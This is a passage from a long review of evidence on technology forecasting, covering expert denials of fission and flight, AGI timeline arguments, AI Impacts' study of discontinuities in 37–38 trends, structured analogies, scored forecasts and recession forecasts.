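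He concludes that the lack of an agreed sign is only weak evidence that AGI is far away. He does not conclude that AGI must be near, and points out that sixty years ago people were also saying it was "fifty years" away.

At a conference where a panel had mostly agreed that AGI was very distant, Yudkowsky asked its members for the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers, in which those asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a date 121 years away. Those asked the same about every task gave a date 44 years away. The questionnaire's design may explain part of the gap, because the people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs. Still, the 77-year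 difference between the two wordings is a reason to worry about relying on the 121-year figure.

An expert's claim that a technology is distant is weaker evidence the more often experts say this when the technology is in fact close. Suppose, using invented figures, that a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and that experts call it distant 98% of the time when it is. If they would also call it distant 90% of the time when it was close, hearing them say so lowers the chance only to 9.3%. If they would do so just 30% of the time when it was close, the chance drops to 3.3%.

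By the autumn of 1941, almost four years before Hiroshima, leading American scientists accepted that an atomic bomb was practicable, while Heisenberg doubted it until he heard news of the bombing. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that three months before Fermi's reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought a chain reaction was distant. The argument is therefore strong against reassurance from people outside the leading projects, but much weaker when people inside them speak freely.

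Yudkowsky's examples are also weaker than he suggests, since neither Wilbur's remark nor Fermi's ten per cent is clearly a failed forecast. He believed Fermi said in 1940 that useful power from fission was fifty years off, but admitted he had not kept the citation.

Ord draws a more modest conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. He says that eminent scientists' denials are a reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it" (quoted in Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?*). This conclusion holds even if experts are only occasionally wrong.

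Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in 2025, in a book with accompanying material online. When they retell Szilard's story on If Anyone Builds It, they conclude that people can sometimes see that a technology is possible before the rest of the world does, and that even a great expert's first reaction is a poor guide. They reject the idea that every remote danger deserves attention, since a small enough chance would not be worth thinking about. Some people defend Fermi by arguing, for instance, that the earth would already have blown up if radioactivity could spread in that way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Fermi was wrong, so such defences show only that one can always find plausible arguments against something true.

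That reply uses the outcome to judge the forecast, which is the habit Fischhoff's experiments measured. The defence may well be bad, but an argument against it would have to rest on what physicists knew in early 1939.

A forecaster can even be surprised without having made a mistake. One reader of the 2017 essay gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The average wait is twenty rolls before every roll, including the last, when the actual wait is one roll. New technologies are rarely that unpredictable, because the people building them can usually see some of the remaining steps. Another reader, who worked on applied machine learning, thought outsiders could also see a little of what remained. New research papers surprised her about as often by how little systems could do as by how much. She would have expected a less even split if secret work had been far ahead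 of published work.

### Hand-picked failures

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird objects mainly to how these writers found their cases. He guesses that they either searched for failed forecasts or already knew of some and used the ones that suited their point.

Out of 1,000 confident denials by experts, ten are mistaken if experts are right 99% of the time, and 990 are mistaken if they are right 1% of the time. Someone looking for four mistakes can find them in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence of how reliable experts are. Four mistakes in four random draws from a very large pool would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of that result is about one in 100 million if experts are right 99% of the time and 96% if they are right 1% of the time.

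Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell use some of the same stories. He thinks they probably got them from one another, but suggests that writers may keep returning to these murky cases because clear ones are hard to find. He had not searched for clear ones himself.

Some readers defended small samples by arguing that a person who has no idea how heavy a gram is can learn a lot by weighing a single sweet from a packet. This works because he takes the sweet at random. He would learn much less if a friend had picked out the heaviest one for him.

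A better reply is that even hand-picked cases can set a minimum for how often surprises happen. If there have been about a hundred advances as important as the bomb and the aeroplane, and those two took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important advances have done so. This minimum holds even if the two were picked because they were surprising and people foresaw all the other 98.

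The 2% is rough because nobody has a principled way to decide which advances belong among the hundred. The aeroplane is a doubtful entry, since people who followed the subject believed the Wrights within months, and removing it halves the figure. Two cases in a hundred are also compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so although 2% is a minimum for past advances, the chance for the next one could be lower.

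Ord's conclusion still holds, because even a 1% chance of being caught out by something deadly may be worth preparing for. But the figure doesn't show that experts who call AGI distant are usually wrong. A fairer test would start from technologies chosen for another reason, as AI Impacts did when it looked for jumps in measured trends.

### Why confident denials fail

The essay *Technology Forecasting* points out that a sceptic usually shows that one method will not work, although a technology needs only one method that does. This argument against confident denials does not depend on anyone's choice of examples. If ten independent methods each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The wartime bomb project tried several ways of getting its explosive at the same time for this reason. Rutherford's remark about proton beams and Perrin's figure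 of 44 tons of uranium were each a sound objection to a single method.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Nearly all of the ninety-two elements Szilard wanted to test fail for the same reason, which is that only a few of the heaviest nuclei split readily when a neutron hits them, so he did not have ninety-two independent chances. *Technology Forecasting* makes exceptions for a goal that physical law forbids and for a process with a step that nobody can bypass. A sceptic who has found such a step has a much better argument than one who has found a flaw in one particular design.

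Counting methods also gives no dates. Ten promising routes to a technology might take ten years or a hundred.

### Two nuclear analogies

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often run two comparisons together. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates them.

One comparison is with the jump in the power of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was 5 million times.

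The other comparison is with a single pile of uranium, which does little until it reaches critical size and then reacts far faster than anyone could have assembled it. Yudkowsky has used this to illustrate an AI that can improve itself. Below some level of ability, each improvement leads to less than one more and the process stops, while above that level improvements multiply.

The jump in explosive power came from moving from chemical energy to nuclear energy, which is vastly more concentrated, with no source of energy in between. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI. She notes that ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions, so the sudden change in a nuclear pile did not cause the jump. The dates also rule out critical mass as the main explanation, even if it prevented small, feeble atomic bombs along the way. The first nuclear explosion came less than seven years after the discovery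 of fission. Even if bombs had grown steadily more powerful throughout those years, each year would have brought around a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

So the suddenness of the bomb gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. The comparison with a nuclear pile may still be good, but only if AI systems speed up their own improvement enough for it to multiply, and only evidence about AI can show whether they do.

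### What people use the nuclear analogy for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. These works describe many differences between the two technologies. AI is software, which is harder to find and count than uranium, and private companies lead its development. No event had produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that Hiroshima produced about those of nuclear weapons. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because many of its uses in these works don't require the two technologies to be very similar.

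Some analogies borrow concepts. In the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither side would attack because the other could destroy it in return. "Superintelligence Strategy" adapts this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries hold back from racing to build superintelligence because their rivals could sabotage the computers it needs.

Others look for mistakes to avoid. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Proposals for AI that lock in one country's lead may look just as unfair to its rivals. Because governments once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy, researchers can also suggest equally drastic measures for AI without seeming ridiculous.

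None of these uses produces a date or a probability. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so the review is a good guide to how people use the analogy but not to how often it misleads them. Different authors also compare AI with different moments. Some choose the years after the discovery of fission, and others choose 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology. This variety does no harm in a study of policy, but it matters in forecasting. A forecaster who thinks AI is where physics was in 1939 will expect something like the atomic bomb in about six years, while one who prefers 1953 will think the equivalent of the bomb already exists.

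### Testing forecasts by analogy

Forecasters may stop at the first analogy that supports what they already believe. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on the record of Milford Haven in Wales and considered no other analogy. Two critics objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

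Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tell this story to explain why they wanted a more disciplined method. Theirs has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, if possible, a list of outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as he can, without yet considering how close they are.
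4. The expert lists similarities and differences, scores each analogy from 0 to 10, and says which of the listed outcomes it matches.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the analogy with the highest score.

The experts supply the cases and the ratings, but a rule makes the forecast.

Green and Armstrong tried the method on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a threat to bomb a neighbour's dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and threw out eight answers from experts who recognised the real conflict. Other experts chose an outcome without any instructions on how to forecast.

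| Conflict | Correct by chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket sales deal | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Dam and water dispute | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
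| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same averages for the two groups of experts. It also reports that 60% of forecasts were right among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Talking the problem over with others did not help.

Unaided experts hardly beat chance, and forecasts from structured analogies were more accurate than theirs in seven of the eight conflicts. But most of the improvement came from two conflicts, the disputes over players' pay and the dam. The average gain across the other six was only about 5 percentage points.

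Another weakness of the comparison is that Green and Armstrong did not assign all the experts to methods at random, and they counted people who were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any as unaided. They say this slightly favoured the unaided group, because those people did a little better than the others in it. But every expert in the analogies group had recalled a similar case, and may therefore have known more about that kind of conflict.

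*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis at Victoria University of Wellington, compares the same methods. In that comparison, structured analogies were right 45% of the time, and simulated interaction, in which people act out the conflict, was right 62% of the time. Game theorists and unaided experts were each right about a third of the time.

Green and Armstrong found little other research on the accuracy of forecasts by analogy. In a marketing study, a method based on past sales promotions was no better than an expert buyer at forecasting the sales of two products. In another experiment, 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first recalled similar assignments were less optimistic and twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

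Green and Armstrong also repeat a story told by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. His team was designing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member how similar teams had fared. The man said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The project took eight years. People retell this story because the analogies were right, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

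The forecasters in all these studies had plenty of precedents, such as strikes, promotions and assignments. An expert on labour disputes can recall many strikes and may have experienced several. Nobody has comparable experience of new technologies that transform the world, so the conditions in which analogies were right 60% of the time are hard to reproduce. The procedure also relies on experts' memories, so it leaves out inventions that were dismissed, came to nothing and were forgotten.

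### Scored technology forecasts

Scoring a list of forecasts counts the failures as well as the successes, provided the list was written before the outcomes were known. The best-known such list is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and contains 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% had come true by the panel's average ratings.

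The panel rated cheap high-capacity communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes among Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts. It rated human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst. Forecasts that named a goal with many routes to it did not consistently do better than those that named a method. Communication and nuclear mining fit that pattern, but hibernation is a goal and direct satellite broadcasting is a method.

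A score of 45% would be excellent if most of the forecasts looked far-fetched in 1967, but poor if they looked about as likely as not. Nobody asked other experts about the same 100 innovations at the time, so there is nothing to compare the score with.

The score can still be compared with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. That alone might mean only that they thought most of the innovations more likely than not, but their second list suggests they were more confident. It gave 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that odds of five to one on are a probability of 83%, so each item on the first list should have had a higher chance than that. They should therefore have got at least 83 of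 the 100 right, but they got about 45. The ratings were partly subjective, since the panellists differed greatly over how many forecasts had come true, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Kahn and Wiener's most cautious claim in the book was that some crisis would probably divert existing trends over a few decades, and that "the turning-point may come at any moment". It was also their safest claim, because hardly any course of events could have proved it wrong.

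Muehlhauser then looked for larger collections of forecasts, because he was advising a foundation on how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that we can learn little from the old forecasts. Many are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and they had little reason to be careful because often nobody planned to check the results.

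The studies Muehlhauser found include retrospective scorings by Fye and colleagues (2013) and by Kott and Perconti (2018), and he says they all suffer from many of these limitations. He thought well enough of Fye and colleagues' methods to commission a follow-up on long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. Both studies compared the forecasts with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser finds neither model convincing. We can easily work out how often a random guesser would be right about whether a president will still be in office next year, but it is much harder to estimate how often one would predict satellite television. A success rate from such a study therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions as much as on the skill of the forecasters.

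Muehlhauser has more confidence in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose questions had fixed answers that allow a fair comparison with chance. By 2005, Tetlock had results mostly for forecasts of up to five years, so the study offers little evidence for the claim, often attributed to it, that expert forecasts are worthless beyond that. Muehlhauser found that accuracy did decline towards chance over those five years, but by less than the claim had led him to expect. The questions were about elections, growth rates and defence budgets, so the results are only a rough guide to forecasting inventions.

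### Too early or too late?

The errors in Kahn and Wiener's list tend to be innovations expected too early. This was almost inevitable, because each forecast said that an innovation would arrive by 2000 and so failed only if it hadn't arrived by then. An innovation that came twenty years sooner than they expected counted as a success. The score also doesn't count important inventions they left out. Lists of foolish denials are skewed the other way, towards innovations expected too late or not at all.

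A forecast that gives a quantity and a date can turn out too high or too low. Two of Muehlhauser's examples of precisely worded forecasts are easy to check. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true figures were about 370 parts per million and just over 6.1 billion, so both forecasts were a few years early. He chose them for their wording, not as a representative sample, and both concern steady trends, which are easier to forecast than inventions.

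The curriculum team and the people with computer assignments also expected to finish sooner than they did. Overall, the scored evidence shows people expecting things too early, while the evidence of experts expecting them too late is mostly anecdotal. This doesn't show that the sceptics are right, because most of the scores come from people who predicted that something would happen. Measuring how often confident denials turn out to be wrong would require a list of denials compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

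## How often technologies jump: a study of 37 trends

To learn how often technologies leap ahead, researchers have to measure many of them, including those that improved gradually. Researchers at AI Impacts spent about five years on this, and Grace published the results in April 2020. The study covers ships, bridges, guns, telegraphs, books, syphilis treatments and chess programs, among other things.

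Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in her opening and 38 in her summary. The tables in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until the same month, also use 38. The difference hardly matters, since the 12 trends with a large, clear jump are about 32% of either total.

### How the researchers measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, they also offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples.

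The researchers then had to decide what to measure. A new cotton gin, for instance, might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs, or how many workers get hurt. They favoured measures that had usable data and looked likely to contain a jump. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to a single street.

For each new record, a researcher judged whether progress so far looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and worked out its average yearly rate. On a straight line, the size of the jump is then

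(new record − old record) / yearly rate − years since the old record.

If a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 100 − 5 = 95 years. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once doesn't count as a jump. For exponential curves, the researchers did the same calculation with logarithms, so each doubling counts equally.

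A jump of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" and one of 100 years or more is "large". A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. When the earlier records are sparse or erratic, a new record can be a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising, because the guess was poor.

### The size of the nuclear jump

Explosives show how the conversion into years works. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares each explosive with the same weight of TNT. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives improved from about 0.5 to about 2 times the power of TNT, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had about 4,500 times the power of its weight in TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 is just over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate.

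The researchers' own fit, which uses more exact figures, gives about 7,000 years. They report that a straight line and an exponential that ignores early gunpowder both give more than 3,000 years. With the rounded figures above, a straight line gives three million years, because power had risen by only 1.5 units in a thousand years. The exact number therefore means very little, but in every version the bomb is thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend.

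The price of explosive power did not clearly jump. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Getting the same energy by building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises that to about $111,000. The $16,800 figure depends on an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot, before take-off for Nagasaki, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. Ordinary bombs also cost more than the price of TNT suggests, because that price covers only the explosive.

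There are too few of these prices to rule out a jump, but they show no sign of one. Nuclear explosives did become cheap later, at very roughly $400 a ton based on an American plan from 2013.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest in whatever people care about most, because they look hard for improvements and find plenty of small ones. The wider data fit this. The 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as product features, which are qualities such as a ship's size that are good to have but aren't the main point, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less clear ones. The other 22 averaged 0.7. But only three trends tracked overall value for money, and those were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed jumps in them.

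Cost per ton is also an odd measure of the atomic bomb's value to an air force. One bomber could deliver the explosive power of twenty thousand tons of TNT, which would otherwise have filled about two thousand bombers.

### The ten large jumps

Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
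| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
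| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power for its weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Another five events caused moderate robust jumps, and 48 more caused jumps that were not robust. Of the 38 trends, 12 had a large robust jump and 20 had a jump of some kind. Large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

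The average trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or one in a thousand years. Among new records, 1.4% were large robust jumps. The two rates differ because many of the trends go for decades or centuries without a new record. For a technology that sets a record every year, a forecaster using the second rate would expect a jump about every seventy years, fourteen times as often as with the first.

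The yearly rate also depends on how one averages. Grace worked out a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates. Pooling the years from all the trends gives only about 0.02% a year, because a few trends include thousands of years with very little data.

All these rates are probably too high for technologies in general. The researchers asked people for examples of abrupt technological change, then picked measures on which those technologies seemed likely to jump. AI Impacts therefore calls its results a loose upper bound. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers studied some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. The trends also overlap. Three measure the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and they produced four of the ten events.

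Still, Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed. At first, many of the suggested cases turned out to be smooth, and she took that as a sign that jumps were rare. Later she found jumps in trends where she had not particularly expected any. Jumps don't seem to be getting more frequent. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused moderate or large robust jumps, seven came before 1960.

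### Does a jump mean faster progress?

In 15 of the trends, Grace saw a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, made a 19-year jump. The record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

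Part of this coincidence comes from the method. Suppose a record that has been rising by one unit a year starts to rise by 20 a year. In the first year it makes 20 years of progress at the old rate, so the researchers would report a 19-year jump. They would probably report another the year after, because they usually started a new trend only at the third point. A sharp speed-up therefore shows up as one or two jumps even when no single advance was unusual.

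An observer who has just seen a jump needs to know how likely it is to bring faster progress, and that chance may be much lower than 14 out of 15. The researchers counted 88 jumps, and Grace's tally shows only that at least 14 of them came with a change of rate, so the chance could be as low as one in six. She made the comparison "at a glance" and thought someone should check it before relying on it.

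### Which jumps could people have foreseen?

Until 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Aircraft had been improving much more steadily than that suggests. The Wrights' machine of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and aircraft couldn't set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they had been getting faster for sixteen years, and all of that progress showed up in the record on one day.

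The first missile to cross an ocean was bound to cause a jump in the record for crossing speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engines cut out. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees to cover a distance R travels horizontally at √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles, that is about 3,550 metres a second, or 6,900 knots. The previous record, set by the Lockheed Constellation in 1945, was 288 knots. Even if rockets had improved by the same small fraction every year, the first one with enough range would have been more than twenty times as fast.

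Someone watching in the early 1950s could have used this to forecast the jump. The forecaster looks for a newcomer that is improving faster than the record holder but doesn't yet qualify, perhaps because its range is too short. They then extend the trend in range to find when the newcomer will qualify, and work out how fast it will be by then.

Grace claims only that someone could plausibly have made the prediction, and she worked backwards from newcomers that succeeded. Other fast-improving newcomers must have stalled before they reached the threshold. Until someone counts those, we can't tell how many false alarms the method would raise.

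There was no such warning of the atomic bomb, because nobody had made even a small nuclear explosive before it, so there was no trend to extend. Physicists could have guessed from the energy in atoms that such an explosive would be enormously powerful, but they could not have predicted from a graph whether anyone would make one.

AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that by the time anyone knew a bomb was possible, it was already worth building. Governments normally improve a weapon in small steps because each step is worth the money. The United States skipped those steps and went almost directly from believing a bomb was possible to spending a fortune on it.

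The superconductors also involved new science. Physicists thought the accepted theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature. This was only slightly above the previous record, but a ceramic was a very surprising material for a superconductor. The next year a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. Anyone who had grasped the importance of the first discovery had some months' notice of the jump.

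Most discoveries in basic science probably do not cause jumps. Grace guesses that the twentieth century had about seventy discoveries of similar importance, most of which gave nobody an immediate new ability. Penicillin did provide one, but it caused no jump in American syphilis deaths or cases. It seems to have been little more effective than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take.

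A few jumps happened mainly because someone wanted something unusual. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It fired a small shell, wore out its barrel quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for years before anyone thought it worth building. To foresee this jump, a forecaster would have had to know what the German army was planning.

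### Testing the measure on the *Great Eastern*

Brunel's huge ship shows how much the measured size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses an exponential curve to estimate that the ship was about 400 years ahead of its time. Taken literally, that estimate means nobody should have built so large a ship until about 2260, but a longer ship appeared in 1899 and one with a greater gross tonnage in 1901.

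The *Great Eastern* was far ahead of its time, but the exponential curve overstated its lead because the curve was based on the Royal Navy's wooden ships. Wooden hulls were reaching their practical limit in the 1850s, and iron ones could be much bigger. Two years later, HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two armoured warships with an iron hull, was 77 years ahead of the same curve.

A hyperbola fits the navy's ships better. The researchers found that 1/tonnage³ had been falling in a roughly straight line, which would reach zero in about 1869, making the tonnage infinite. On this curve a ship of any size was due within 11 years of 1858, so the *Great Eastern* could not have been more than 11 years early. A ship ten times as big would have got the same score. The score is small because ship size had been growing at an accelerating rate that could not continue, so it isn't evidence that the ship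 was unremarkable.

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere instead measures the same ship's jump by the time until somebody built a longer one, which was 41 years. This method needs no curve, and its answer is the easiest of the three to believe. But nobody could have worked it out until 1899, so it doesn't help anyone recognise a jump when it happens.

Sempere also studied the time it takes to travel round the world. The steamships and trains of 1870 were 740 years ahead of the trend if one measures the time itself, or 1,986 years ahead if one measures its logarithm. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead by the first measure and 27.5 by the second. The first measure is hard to defend, because its trend would soon have predicted negative travel times.

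The size of the telegraph's jump depends mostly on the length of the message. AI Impacts calculated that the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a message of 140 characters. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was no advance for messages longer than about 1,400 words, which a ship would have carried faster. It also failed after about a month.

The same caution applies to AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Many researchers date the present boom in neural networks from that victory, yet AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates. That trend was based on only the two previous years of the contest, so the comparison is weak evidence. Error rates also can't fall below zero, which limits how large a jump can be measured against a straight-line trend. The finding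 is only that AlexNet did not jump far ahead in error rates, so 2012 may still have been a turning point.

### Objections and other counts

*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) states that no known results showed statistically reliable jumps in performance. When a technology improves quickly and some of the data are missing, two distant points can look like a jump. This is a good objection to the older records. AI Impacts found two cotton gins before Eli Whitney's that seemed to be over a thousand years ahead, and attributed these apparent jumps to its own ignorance of earlier machines. The objection is weaker for the bomb or the intercontinental missile, because it is hard to imagine what intermediate weapons historians could have missed.

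A reader of Sempere's later work raised the opposite objection. He argued that with enough archives and variables, someone can make any development look smooth afterwards, which doesn't help people who weren't watching the right variable. He thought it would be more useful to ask whether a development was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. AI Impacts did not set out to measure this kind of surprise, so the objection limits how the data can be used but doesn't make them wrong.

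In his second count, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. These judgments are his own impressions, mostly from encyclopedia articles, and he suspected that he saw too many jumps.

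Sempere assumed that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust, or four in fifty. A researcher from AI Impacts pointed out that the group had already studied eight of the fifty technologies. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big, and the group had confirmed three of those seven. Applying that proportion to all 12 gives about five in fifty, or 10%, so his guess was reasonable. Both figures are far below the 32% in the AI Impacts sample, as one would expect if that sample leaned towards jumps.

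*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) gives a different picture of ordinary progress, using a much larger dataset of 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the speed of a memory chip, the study tracked roughly the best 1% of products and counted an advance whenever this frontier improved by more than 26% between consecutive observations. Most episodes of advance (78%) lasted a single year. On average, the first year of an advance accounted for 79% of the total gain over the three years that began with it.

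So in electronics a lull usually followed an advance, the reverse of what Grace noticed. The two results may not conflict, because M'Hamdi and Jeong looked only at periods that began with an advance, so the first year was bound to look better than the next two. Their advances are also far smaller than hers, and in a fast-moving industry 26% may be little more than a normal year's progress. Using 204 capabilities, they also found that adding information about the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers did not improve forecasts of the next advance.

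Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Grace's work as evidence that large jumps are rare in "highly optimized domains". It also offers an explanation, which is that progress usually depends on solving many smaller problems. If all of them must be solved, a breakthrough on one still leaves progress limited by the others, and if they can substitute for one another, their separate ups and downs tend to average out. This is a sound argument for expecting smooth progress most of the time, but Grace's data don't test it directly, because she left open whether trends jump less when people work harder on them. Explosives had the largest jump in the table, even though armies had wanted more powerful ones for centuries.

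Sempere also estimated a yearly rate of jumps. Technologies that jumped took 88 years on average to do so, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginnings if those were later. That is a rate of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at some point. Only about one in ten technologies has a large robust jump, so the rate for technologies in general is 0.1% a year. Grace's average is also 0.1% a year, but the agreement is partly luck, because Sempere's figure includes a guess and Grace's comes from trends chosen because they looked jumpy.

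At 0.1% a year, a given measure has about a 1% chance of a large jump in the next decade. But a new technology can matter in many ways, and people will call it a leap if it jumps on any one of them. Someone who follows ten independent measures at that rate has nearly a 10% chance of seeing at least one large jump in that time.

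## Recessions: a scored record of calling turning points

A large jump in any one technology happens about once in a thousand years, so nobody has a record of calling such jumps that could be scored. Recessions are much more common, with nine in the United States between 1960 and 2022. Economists have published dated forecasts for decades, and one committee decides when each American recession began and ended. Researchers can therefore count both the misses and the false alarms, which they cannot do with the histories of fission and flight.

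Economists call the month in which an economy stops growing and starts to shrink a turning point, although the new direction seldom lasts long. American recessions since 1945 have averaged about ten months, according to the NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*. (The NBER, or National Bureau of Economic Research, is the private organisation whose committee sets the dates.)

### Forecasts a year ahead

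*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares the consensus forecast, the average from a regular survey of private economists, with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms | Share of recession forecasts that came true |
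|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

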